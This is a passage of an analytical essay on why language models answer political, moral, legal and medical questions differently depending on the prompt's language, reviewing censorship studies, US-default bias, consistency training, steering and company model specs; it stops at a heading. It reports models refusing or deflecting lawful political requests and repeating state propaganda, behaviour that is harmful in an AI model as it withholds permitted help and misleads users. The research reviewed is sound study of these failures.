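
### Political figures in six languages

A test in only two languages can't show whether Chinese is special or whether any change of language would have a similar effect. Noels and colleagues used a much larger set of answers, in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The Chinese models were DeepSeek V2.5, Qwen 2.5 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, all of which now have successors.

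DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, not in Chinese. So did the French model Mistral, which suggests that Chinese rules weren't the cause. Some of the answers counted as refusals said only that the model didn't know the person, and a model trained on less Arabic text may know fewer people in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o were the ones that refused more often in Chinese. Unlike DeepSeek and Qwen, two Russian models refused most often, or nearly so, in their developers' own language.

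Refusals varied more clearly with the subject of the question. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about people born elsewhere, and the Russian models refused questions about people born in Russia most often. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models treat the same request differently when it concerns China. In both studies, the subject seems to matter more than the language.

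ERNIE rarely refused to describe Chinese figures, so a test that counted only refusals would have made it look like one of the more open models. But it often left things out. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model didn't mention something that at least 80% of the models did, such as an accusation of a particular crime. This is weak evidence about China, because the models reached that level of agreement about crimes for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures. Some omissions may also be real disagreements with the other models, most of which were Western, or result from ERNIE's answers being shorter than average.

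### Why some tests find no difference between languages

Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 questions on about 30 topics and found that the answers in English, French and Japanese were "almost identical" to those in Mandarin. A US government evaluation seems to contradict this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

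The two tests covered different models, and Chinese models vary a good deal. The tests also measured different things. Reporters Without Borders counted both refusals and official-sounding answers as censorship and gave no rates, so its results might not show a moderate difference between languages. CAISI reports agreement with particular talking points, so a model that withholds a great deal can still score low.

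A model can repeat little propaganda in English and still refuse to help organize a petition in Beijing. Among later versions of Kimi tested in English, K2.5 repeated propaganda on only one of Ko's ten questions, and K2.6 refused 85% of Liu and colleagues' requests about China. Moonshot may have changed the model between versions, but the results are compatible even if it didn't.

| Test | Chinese models | Topics | What the testers counted | Result |
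|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 4, mostly from 2023 | Censored events and people | Short refusals | More in Chinese than in English |
| Liu and colleagues | 4, recent | Help with lawful political activity | Refusals, then also deflections | Far more deflections in Chinese |
| Ko | 6 | Taiwan | Answers that accept Taiwan's sovereignty | 25% in Chinese, 17% in English |
| Reporters Without Borders | 3 | Party, leaders, territory, scandals | Refusals and official positions | Almost no difference |
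| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Party talking points | Agreement | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |

The results also depend on the topics tested. Reporters Without Borders asked about the subjects on which the Chinese government allows the least disagreement, such as one-party rule, Xi Jinping and the camps for Uyghurs. A Chinese company has good reason to control its model's answers on those subjects in every language. It may pay less attention to other subjects in English, so a test that covers more of them would be more likely to find a difference between languages.

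The way Reporters Without Borders accessed the models may also have reduced the differences. It used the companies' own chatbots, at least one of which had a filter, as the vanishing list of Nobel laureates showed. A filter that recognizes a topic in any language would make the answers more alike. The testers also set each account's language to simplified Chinese. If they kept that setting for the English questions, the chatbots may still have treated them as Chinese users. According to Ko, Naseh and colleagues found differences between hosted and local versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, so a result from a company's app may not hold for a downloaded copy.

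The tests agree more closely on DeepSeek. NIST, reporting an earlier evaluation, says that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. According to the security news site iHLS, the evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and the pattern was consistent in English and Chinese. That matches what Reporters Without Borders found. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports a related result for five Chinese models, including DeepSeek. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave the models ten false claims from state-affiliated media, and they repeated or failed to correct them 60% of the time.

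Newer evidence on DeepSeek comes from one of Waight's co-authors, who compared nine current models with one another in each language as a follow-up to the team's study. He had a language model judge which of two answers was more favorable to China, and he fitted a score to each model so that:

chance that A's answer is judged more favorable = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favorable of the nine models in both Chinese and English, though this doesn't show that it is equally favorable in both languages. A spot check of its English answers found party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", which the chatbots tested by Reporters Without Borders had used in Chinese.

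Comparing only a model's own answers in two languages would miss this. DeepSeek R1, for example, failed on all ten of Ko's questions in both Chinese and English.

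## Should the language of a question decide what the model assumes about the user?

Often the only information a chatbot has about a user is the language of the question. People leave out what seems obvious to them, so someone might ask in Spanish for the emergency number without saying where they are. The language is a useful clue, since it makes Mexico far more likely than Japan. But it doesn't show whether the user is in Mexico, where the number is 911, or in Spain, where it is 112, and a wrong guess could seriously harm someone.

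People who want models to use the language of a question as a clue about the user argue that ignoring it isn't neutral, because a model that treats an Indonesian question like an English one will probably answer for the United States. People who object argue that language is weak evidence about the user. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries. Emigrants keep their language, so a Turkish speaker in Berlin may need to know German law. Many people also write in English as a second language, so a question in English about retirement may come from a Korean engineer.

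Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, measured what models assume. They put 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country. The correct answers covered 49 countries and regions, 20 of them for Spanish alone. For the 11 languages other than English, they calculated:

US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share of correct local answers that match the US answer

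The second term corrects for local answers that happen to match the US answer, such as Indonesia's drinking age of 21. On average, 50% of responses included the US answer, but only 26% of the correct local answers matched it, which gives a bias of 24 percentage points.

In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which was unnecessary but not wrong. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of a local one. For example, when asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution.

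Within a language, the models favored countries with more speakers. In Spanish, answers for Mexico, Spain and Argentina made up a larger share of the models' answers than of the correct answers, and those for Honduras and Bolivia a smaller share. A model that has to make a single guess should favor the larger countries, but then it will regularly be wrong for Hondurans. These questions were all factual. Language is an even weaker clue to a user's moral views, because knowing that she is Honduran doesn't help much in predicting which side she takes on a question that divides Hondurans.

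### One user, two languages

Guessing from the language is easiest to defend when the model has nothing else to go on. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, study the case where the model does know who the user is. They define cross-lingual cultural inconsistency as a change in the meaning of an answer when the user's profile and the question stay the same and only the language changes:

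answer(user, question, language 1) ≠ answer(user, question, language 2)

In their example, the profile describes a British user, but the model answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They count this as a failure to follow instructions, because the model relied on the language of the question instead of the profile. When there is no profile, they say that adapting to the language is often appropriate.

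Suppose that Rosa grew up in Mexico and now lives in Chicago, and that her profile says so. She asks in English how old her son must be to drink alcohol legally, and later asks again in Spanish. The drinking age is 21 in Chicago and 18 in Mexico. Three models might answer her like this:

| | Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Consistent? | Right for Rosa? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 21 | 18 | No | Only in English |
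| Model B | 18 | 18 | Yes | No |
| Model C | 21 | 21 | Yes | Yes |

Model A is inconsistent in Resck and colleagues' sense, while Model B is perfectly consistent but wrong both times. Resck and colleagues therefore separately measure how well the answers fit the profile, which they call persona adherence.

The case is harder if Rosa asks whether she should move her mother into a care home. Her profile doesn't list her values, so the model might still learn something from the language she uses. Perhaps she writes in Spanish because she wants to forward the answer to her sister in Puebla. A model that leans toward the care home in English and against it in Spanish could be making a reasonable guess each time from slightly different evidence.

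But Rosa has the same mother and the same values in both conversations, so any difference between the two answers comes from the model's guesses about her. Asking her a question, such as what her mother wants, would help her more than either guess.

### Medical questions

Medical researchers have mostly settled this question through how they build their tests, without arguing about it. According to the literature review in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, most multilingual medical tests consist of questions translated from one language, with the original answer key. Two of these tests extend a Spanish licensing exam to four languages and keep the Spanish physicians' answers in every language. Researchers usually translate because medical questions in other languages are scarce. Few of them defend the assumption that the correct answer is the same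 everywhere, yet they count any difference between languages as the model's error.

The assumption is sound for a question about how a drug works, but it fails where medical practice rightly varies. Guidelines for screening and for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, differ between countries. American doctors estimate fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age. The review also describes a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks on a widely used test partly because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

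In these examples the correct answer depends on the country and its health system, and language is only a rough guide to either. A physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires can ask the same question in Spanish and need different answers. A test that accepted one answer per language would still be wrong for some of them.

The researchers also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States which approach they preferred. Averaged across the three countries, 19% of anthropologists chose consistency, compared with 54% of medical professionals and 61% of language technology researchers. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany and 43% in the United States.

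These figures don't show what the respondents would want for Rosa. The survey's two main positions were that language should not influence the answer, and that the answer should follow the medical approaches of the culture tied to the language. Someone who thinks patients in Spain and Argentina should get different advice, whatever language they write in, fits neither position well. The researchers found no study that tested whether patients do better with consistent answers or adapted ones.

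### Asking for the user's context

The simplest remedy is for users to say where they live, or for the model to ask. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested the first of these on models from 2024. They asked questions with two possible answers, one American and one from a country where people speak the language of the question. Then they added a sentence such as "I live in Turkey." The table shows how often Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer, where guessing would give 50%:

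| | Language alone (%) | With the country stated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62 | 88 |
| France | 60 | 90 |
| Russia | 55 | 86 |
| Turkey | 56 | 91 |

The model therefore had most of the local knowledge but often failed to use it when the language was the only cue. For example, GPT-4o answered in Japanese that pumpkins are orange, but gave their color as green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

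When Veselovsky and colleagues asked models for short stories, the stories written for a stated country were more alike than those written without one, and a language model judged them more stereotyped. The increase in similarity was small for GPT-4o and larger for the Gemma models. A user who asks for moral advice and mentions that she lives in Turkey might similarly get the answer of an imagined typical Turk.

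Even when a prompt names a country, a model may not answer accordingly. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country named and found that the more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its remaining errors that were American answers. The medical researchers gave their survey to 11 models and told them to answer as a doctor from a particular country. The models favored consistency for every country and didn't reproduce the difference between German and American doctors.

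Relying on users to state their context also requires them to know that it matters and be willing to reveal it. A dissident may have good reason not to tell a chatbot where she lives. If the model asks instead, the user has to send an extra message but at least learns that the answer depends on context. None of these experiments tested a model trained to ask. The closest behavior came from GPT-4o, which declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when no country was stated.

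### Training for agreement

A developer can instead train the model to give the same answer in every language. Resck and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as which sport is the most popular. Each option was typical of a different country, and the researchers had removed any mention of a country from the questions. The method works in three steps:

1. The model answers each training question in eight languages.
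2. The answer chosen in the most languages becomes the target, provided that at least two languages chose it and no other answer tied with it.
3. Further training makes the model prefer the target to another answer in all eight languages. Where the model had originally disagreed with the target, the other answer is the one it gave.

The method needs no answer key, and English has no special role in the vote. To measure agreement, the researchers adapted a standard statistic, Fleiss's kappa:

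κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if all the languages always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. With four options, chance agreement is about 25%.

They tested three models on 79 new questions, in versions with different answer options. To supply a profile, they told the model "You are a person from Mexico," or from one of seven other countries. This differs a little from their definition, since it gives the model an identity and says nothing about the user. The table shows averages over the eight countries:

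| | Agreement (κ) before training | After | Answers that fit the stated country before training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.324 | 0.409 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.424 | 0.473 | 49.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.618 | 0.664 | 58.4 | 55.9 |

With the improvement, two languages gave the same answer about 75% of the time for Gemma, up from 71%, and 56% of the time for Qwen, up from about 49%. The paper's main gains are somewhat larger, at 0.07 to 0.10, but they come from questions without a profile, where Resck and colleagues think adaptation is often appropriate.

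The last two columns matter more for someone like Rosa. The models' answers became more alike across languages without fitting the stated country better, and Llama's fitted it clearly worse. Llama also lost 7.8 points on a test of knowledge about the eight countries and 5.5 points on questions about other countries. A version of the training that gave less weight to languages in which the model's confidence was low restored most of what Llama had lost, and 48.2% of its answers then fitted the stated country.

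After the training, agreement also rose on questions without answer options in 29 of 30 comparisons, though only 12 of the increases were statistically significant. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) tests a related method, which trains a model to rank possible answers in the same order in each language. It reports better consistency on three datasets covering 26 languages, with accuracy unchanged or improved. Resck and colleagues asked about topics such as food and sport, so their gains may not extend to questions about Taiwan or caring for one's parents.

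### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering changes a model's answers without retraining it. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and record its internal activity as long lists of numbers. They average the lists for each set and subtract the second average from the first. Adding some of that difference to the model's internal activity while it writes shifts its answers toward the first set.

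Veselovsky and colleagues used steering to make answers more local. They took the difference in the model's internal activations between prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and added it when the model answered questions that named no country. Gemma 2 9B's share of local answers for Turkey rose from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the user stated the country. But the steered model's stories stayed nearly as varied as before and were less stereotyped than those written for a stated country.

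Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, used steering for the opposite purpose, to make political answers more alike. They first rotated the model's internal activity for each language to line up with its activity for English, so that one direction would mean roughly the same thing in every language. Then they steered the model from politically slanted answers toward neutral ones, more strongly when it was more certain.

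They measured the effect with the Political Compass in 32 languages. These are some of the average scores, where negative means left-wing or libertarian:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

Steering cut the distance between the two most extreme languages, Portuguese and Zulu, from 5.1 points to 1.7. But each language kept between 31% and 44% of its original score, so the model still leaned left in Portuguese and right in Zulu, and the order of the languages hardly changed.

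An average near zero is also weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that takes strong left-wing positions on half the statements and strong right-wing positions on the rest would get the same score. Nadeem and colleagues report little loss of quality from steering, but they measured quality with a program that scored features such as length and variety of vocabulary. They tried steering on only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use it on models with published weights but not on ChatGPT or Claude.

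### Translating every question

A company could translate every question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. Users who ask the same question in different languages would then get much the same answer, apart from translation errors and random variation. This requires no retraining, but each answer takes longer and costs more.

The closest evidence compares how well models answer the same questions in English and in local languages. For *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions in local languages about the cultures of eight Asian countries and had people check the English translations. Models often did better in English than in languages with little training text, so a speaker of such a language might get a more accurate answer if the question is translated into English.

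For Chinese and Japanese, the advantage of English shrank or reversed. GPT-4o answered 71.4% of the text questions about Korean culture correctly in Korean and 68.8% in English. Zheng and colleagues think some local terms are rare in English text. One example is the name of a lineage among the ancestors of the Uyghurs, which has no standard English form. Political words could cause the same problem, since "liberal" and *libéral* have different meanings. The study used checked translations, so a system that translates automatically would probably do worse.

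Translation also removes the language as a clue about the user. Someone who asks in Indonesian what the drinking age is would look like any other English speaker unless the system passed on the original language.

A milder version would leave the question in its original language and only make the model reason in one language. Many users would probably still get different answers, because translating the story alone reversed many verdicts in Li and colleagues' experiment.

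### Changing the training data

A developer could change the lopsided text that the model learns from, for example by removing copied state news or adding more writing by Hondurans and Zulu speakers. The other remedies apply only after the model has learned from that text. Changing the text could also improve answers for users who never mention where they live.

Waight and colleagues changed a small model's answers by training it on scripted news, so leaving such text out of a commercial model's training data would probably change its answers too, though this evidence is indirect. The medical researchers suggest training models on questions written in each region and having them look up national guidelines, but they didn't test either idea.

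Changing the pretraining data would probably take more work than any other remedy, because a developer would have to repeat much of the pretraining and decide which text counts as propaganda. There may also not be enough Zulu text to add. Changing the post-training data takes less work, and a developer might not need new examples in every language, since political training in English alone carried over to four other European languages. But answers in the languages without new examples would then depend more on the English ones.

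### Agreement on the English answer

Critics fear that a model that gives everyone the same answer will usually give the one English speakers get. Translating every question into English makes this almost certain. Steering may have the same effect, and Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that lining up the other languages with English may leave a bias toward the politics of the English-speaking world.

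Resck and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by giving each language one vote. The winning answers were more American than the models' original ones, with the US share up by as much as 4.1 percentage points. Voting can't correct a slant that appears in most of the languages. If a model already gives American answers in Spanish and Korean, those answers add to the American vote.

However, the trained models didn't follow the targets that far. No country's share of their answers changed by more than 1.2 points, and in Gemma the American share fell slightly. This is reassuring, but only about one method on everyday questions. Resck and colleagues still recommend using the method only where a profile specifies which culture the answers should fit, and checking which countries the answers favor before releasing the model. They also warn that a developer could replace the vote with a chosen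 answer and so impose one culture's view in every language.

A better reply is that agreement across languages doesn't have to mean agreement across users. Rosa should get Chicago's drinking age in both languages, and her sister in Puebla should get Mexico's in both. But training on the most popular answer isn't designed to do this, which may be why the models' answers didn't fit the user's stated country any better afterward. A developer would have to train on the answer that suits each profile. That is easy for the drinking age, but for the care home question someone would have to decide what suits a Mexican woman in Chicago, and the model would again be guessing from a stereotype.

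### Equal answers and hidden influence

Training a model to give the same answers in every language could also close the gap without removing its cause. Suppose a model takes the Chinese government's side in 80 of 100 answers in Chinese and 40 of 100 in English. Training might bring both figures to 60, or to 80. Either way, the model would look consistent, but English speakers would read more of the official account than before.

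Users are affected by what a model writes, not by what it has stored, so if its answers about the Uyghurs are accurate in every language, it hardly matters that it once learned the official phrases. But a vote among languages can still select an inaccurate answer, and the old pattern might return on subjects that the training didn't cover. Resck and colleagues leave open whether their training changes what the model has learned or only the behavior built on it.

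A more practical argument for equal answers is that English answers get the most scrutiny, so Chinese speakers who got the same answers would benefit from every error found and corrected in English. But outsiders noticed the influence of state media on American models because answers differed between languages, and a company that removed those differences would also remove a way to detect that influence. To show that it had done more than make the answers match, the company would have to compare the answers in each language with independent evidence before and after the change.

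## Which questions may have different answers in different languages

Independent evidence can settle how many people an airstrike killed, but not whether a daughter should give up her job to look after her father. Whether it is a fault for a model's answers to differ between languages therefore depends a good deal on the question.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, built this idea into a test of how well models judge the values expressed in 4,750 answers in 14 languages. Annotators first classified each issue as global or regional, and as a matter of consensus or pluralism. A global issue still matters outside its original setting, while a regional one depends on local culture, law or history. On a consensus issue, one legal, scientific or moral standard applies, and an answer has to follow it. On a pluralism issue, the conclusion depends on a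 person's beliefs, and an answer has to cover the main viewpoints without promoting one of them and respect local laws and feelings.

Much of the disagreement over moral and political questions returns when someone has to decide which of them may have different answers in different languages. Chen and colleagues note that Americans may see LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights, while many Arab countries treat them as violations of traditional morality. Each side could claim a consensus for its view. Requiring answers to respect local laws is also risky, because a frank answer about a king could break that rule in a country that bans criticism of him.

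It helps to divide questions more finely, into five kinds, and to ask what a moral realist, a moral relativist and a value pluralist would each accept. The table assumes that the user's situation stays the same and only the prompt language changes:

| What may differ? | Realist | Relativist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Political description | Names and emphasis | Also words of praise or blame | Also which real value the description stresses |
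| Local law or custom | Nothing, once the place is known | The same | The same |
| Policy choice | Nothing, unless two options are equally good | The recommendation, if the groups' standards differ | The recommendation, within reason |
| Moral judgment | Nothing, unless either choice is permissible | The verdict, if the language identifies the user's community | The verdict, within reason |

The columns overlap, because a realist can also be a pluralist and think that real values conflict and that no single ranking of them is correct. The realist in the table thinks there is usually one correct answer.

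### Recorded facts

Relativism is about moral standards, so a relativist, like a realist, can't accept that two conflicting death tolls for the same event are both correct. A pluralist can't accept this either, because a conflict between values doesn't change how many people died.

All three can accept differences in how a model explains a fact. A model might need to explain who a Kurdish politician is when it answers in Turkish but not when it answers in Kurdish. If the sources disagree about a number, the model can report the range, as long as it does so in both languages. But an omission can mislead as badly as a false number, as when a model tells users writing in simplified Chinese about the Uyghurs' music and leaves out the camps.

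For recorded facts, developers should require that evidence outweigh popular belief. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It defines an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Counting popular agreement works badly for facts that a government has hidden. If the newspapers never reported a massacre, a large part of the population may sincerely deny it, and the denial would then count as reasonable. The definition lets developers add further restrictions, so they can add this requirement about evidence.

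### Political descriptions

People who agree on all the facts of an event can still describe it differently. They may call the armed men who seized a town rebels, terrorists or freedom fighters, and each of these terms combines a description of what the men did with a judgment of it.

Some differences between languages are only conventions. The islands that English speakers call the Falklands are *las Malvinas* in ordinary Spanish, and a model that uses the usual name in each language hasn't taken a side. But it would contradict itself if it said in English that the islands belong to Britain and in Spanish that they belong to Argentina.

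For a realist, whether "terrorist" is the right word depends on what the men did and perhaps on whether it was wrong, and neither changes with the language. A relativist can say that whether to condemn the men depends on the standards of the user's community. But if the word also implies that they attacked civilians, even a relativist should use it only if they did. A pluralist can accept one description that stresses public order and another that stresses freedom, though someone who reads only one will miss a value that matters.

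One way to test whether a difference in wording is only a convention is to translate the description into the other language and ask the model whether it is accurate. A model should readily accept that *las Malvinas* are the Falklands. If it calls a group "terrorists" in Russian but rejects the same sentence as biased in Ukrainian, the difference is more than a convention.

### Laws and customs

Suppose someone asks, "Can I leave my house to a friend instead of my children?" French law reserves part of a parent's estate for the children, while English law mostly lets parents choose, so a person in Lyon and a person in Leeds should get different answers. Realists can accept this because the law differs in a relevant way between the two cases. But once the user says that she and the house are in Lyon, she should get the answer under French law whether she writes in French or English. Relativists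 and pluralists can agree with all of this.

Realists, relativists and pluralists disagree about whether people should follow a custom. Suppose that daughters in some region customarily inherit half as much as sons. All three can accept an answer that reports the custom accurately. A realist may want the model to add, in every language, that the custom is unfair. A relativist who judges by local standards may find nothing to criticize, unless the custom conflicts with the community's own principles or with constraints that every adequate morality must meet. A pluralist would ask whether the custom protects something of value, such as a farm too small to divide, or simply ignores the daughters' interests.

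Developers can't easily check whether a model correctly identifies which answers should vary by place. Even in medicine, where the distinction is fairly clear, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* found no test that separates questions with one answer everywhere from those on which national guidelines legitimately differ.

### Policy choices

Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on predictions, values and the country. The right answer may differ between Switzerland and Bolivia because their wages and prices differ. Within Switzerland, a given increase will have the same effects on jobs whatever language voters read about it in. All three views therefore require a model to make the same predictions about that increase in German and French.

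It is harder to say whether the model's recommendation may differ between languages. A relativist might let it follow the standards of each language community, but a national law binds German and French speakers alike, so she has to say whose standards should govern a decision they make together. A pluralist can think either vote is reasonable, which is a good reason to explain the case for each, but not to recommend a yes in French and a no in German. A realist may believe one vote is better and still want the model to leave the choice to the voters. All three can accept a model that makes no recommendation in any language.

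### Moral judgments

Relativists, realists and pluralists disagree most over moral questions, such as whether adult children must support their parents. A relativist can accept opposite answers for users from communities with different standards, but a realist usually can't. A pluralist has no reason to choose an answer based on the prompt language.

Some moral questions leave less room for different answers. If someone asks whether a man may beat his wife for disobeying him, realists can say no in every language, and pluralists can say that no reasonable ranking of values gives her safety so little weight. Relativists who accept limits on what counts as an adequate morality can agree. Relativists who accept no such limits may have to say yes for some societies, which many philosophers take as a reason to reject that form of relativism.

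A developer doesn't have to decide which view is right before acting. If all three views reject a difference, it is a fault. Where the views disagree, the model can often avoid the problem by giving the user more than one answer.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Researchers have worked out several ways to do this. Sorensen and colleagues define three, which have quite different consequences for prompt language.

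The first is Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the political scientists' term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer:

output(question) = all reasonable answers

If everyone's views help to define what is reasonable, the model should present the same range of views in every language. If each language has its own range, a view common in English could disappear from the Arabic answer, even though the people who never hear that view are the ones the model could most easily inform. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a poorly supported view seems as strong as a well-supported one. They suggest including how much support each answer has.

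In steerable pluralism, the model takes up a perspective that someone has specified:

output(question, perspective) = an answer that faithfully reflects the perspective

A user who asks for a Confucian view of care homes should get one, whether they write in English or Chinese. But writing in Chinese isn't a request for a Confucian view, so this form of pluralism gives little support to answers that change with the prompt language. A changed answer may also misrepresent the view it is meant to reflect. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can respond to a demographic label with stereotypes.

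Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would:

chance that the model gives an answer ≈ share of the population that would give it

This form of pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does, supports differences between languages most directly, because Chinese speakers and English speakers are different populations. It is also the least suitable for advice. If 70% of Chinese speakers think that adult children must support their parents, the model would say yes to about seven in ten Chinese-speaking users and no to the rest, and each user would see only one answer. If 30% of a population denied a massacre, the model would deny it in 30% of its answers unless the developer ruled that out. Sorensen and colleagues propose this form mainly for uses such as simulating a population or testing a survey, and they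 ask whose views a general product like ChatGPT should match.

"The speakers of the language" is not a good answer to that question. Wu and Bodhwani show why with invented figures for two groups of equal size:

| Share choosing option A (%) | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 | 20 |
| Second group | 20 | 80 |
| Both together | 50 | 50 |

The model's answers match the combined population exactly but are off by 60 points for each group. If the groups were Spanish speakers in Mexico and in Spain, the model would get a perfect score on a test that grouped people only by language.

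Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism in models and related subjects. Of the works that met their stricter criteria, four dealt with Overton pluralism, which means presenting the range of reasonable views, for a whole population, and none for a particular country or subgroup. A developer who wanted to present that range for Honduras, for example, would have little research to follow.

### English as the baseline

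Most tests compare other languages with English. There is nothing wrong with subtracting an English score from a Spanish one, but people can easily start treating the English answer as correct and the Spanish one as a deviation.

Some medical researchers have openly used English answers as the standard for other languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* describes a study in which researchers translated English reference answers into other languages, treated agreement with them as a matter of safety, and concluded that it was "Better to Ask in English". They didn't examine whether the English answers were more useful to the people who asked.

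Where the press is free, journalists can expose a government's false claims, and their corrections will be in the text that a model learns from. This is a better reason to trust English text on some subjects, but it applies equally to Swedish text or to text from Taiwan. It also has little bearing on moral questions, because a free press can publish every view without settling which is right.

English answers need the same scrutiny, particularly about English-speaking countries. In 1953, for example, American and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. A tester could ask about the coup in English and Persian and look for omissions in both answers. Iran's government controls its press, so the Persian answer wouldn't be a safe baseline either, and the tester should compare both answers with the documents the American government has since released.

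The choice of judges can also make English the standard. Chen and colleagues had people label the answers in their test, then had five language models recheck those labeled appropriate. If at least four models disagreed with the label, the answer went back to the annotators. Two of the five models were Chinese, but Chinese models, like the others, seem to have learned mainly from English. Earlier, the researchers had used Gemini to play people of ten nationalities and found that some pairs, such as Arab and German, agreed on fewer than 70% of answers. Because Gemini played all ten, these figures are weak evidence of how much real Arabs and Germans disagree.

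A good baseline depends on the question. A tester can check factual answers against the evidence, and legal answers against the text of the law in force where the user lives. For moral questions, the tester can compare the answers in each language, including English, with the views of that language's speakers, without assuming that any group is right. If the comparison needs a common reference language, the tester can change it and see whether the result holds, as Waight and colleagues did when they replaced English with Spanish and Chinese.

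### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim at

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules because the way a model responds should suit each user's preferences, which vary with language, culture and the individual. The company kept a firmer rule that models should approach questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

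In this account, a model may adapt the style of its answers to the user's language, but it should be equally objective in every language. For example, it could be more formal in Japanese than in English, but it shouldn't take Beijing's side on Taiwan just because the user wrote in simplified Chinese.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the new version, "care", one of the five values, also includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI added a default about social norms. This could conflict with objectivity, because social norms in some places discourage frank talk about the monarchy or homosexuality, and a model could treat a user's language as a sign that those norms apply.

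OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limits how much such a sign can change the model's behavior. It ranks instructions by authority. Context can override guidelines, the lowest level, without anyone asking, but only an explicit request can override defaults at the next level up. In OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, localization must never override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A prompt in Thai could therefore make the model more formal, but it couldn't by itself remove a higher-level default. The exception is large because some countries' laws require censorship. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes for local laws, especially where they could affect fundamental rights, but it doesn't promise to refuse to make them.

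*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new spec with an older version and reports that the section containing the localization rule is unchanged, so the rule probably still applies.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company's models follow instructions instead of deciding for themselves which ones serve society, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a model that tells someone whether to support her parents is still making a moral judgment, on a smaller scale. If it says yes in one language and no in another, its developer has in effect allowed two different judgments.

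Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in a constitution, which Mowshowitz says emphasizes character more and rules less than the Model Spec does. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides of moral and political disputes. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, and it warns against flattening the world's diversity. The passage on even-handedness is about people with different views rather than different languages.

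A model could be even-handed in each language and still give different answers. Its Russian answer could fall halfway between the views common in Russian text, and its Ukrainian answer halfway between the views common in Ukrainian text. Each would look fair on its own, but the two might disagree about who started the war.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. A difference between languages may therefore be unintended and violate the company's own standard.

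### Four checks

Someone who finds a difference between a model's answers in two languages can check four things:

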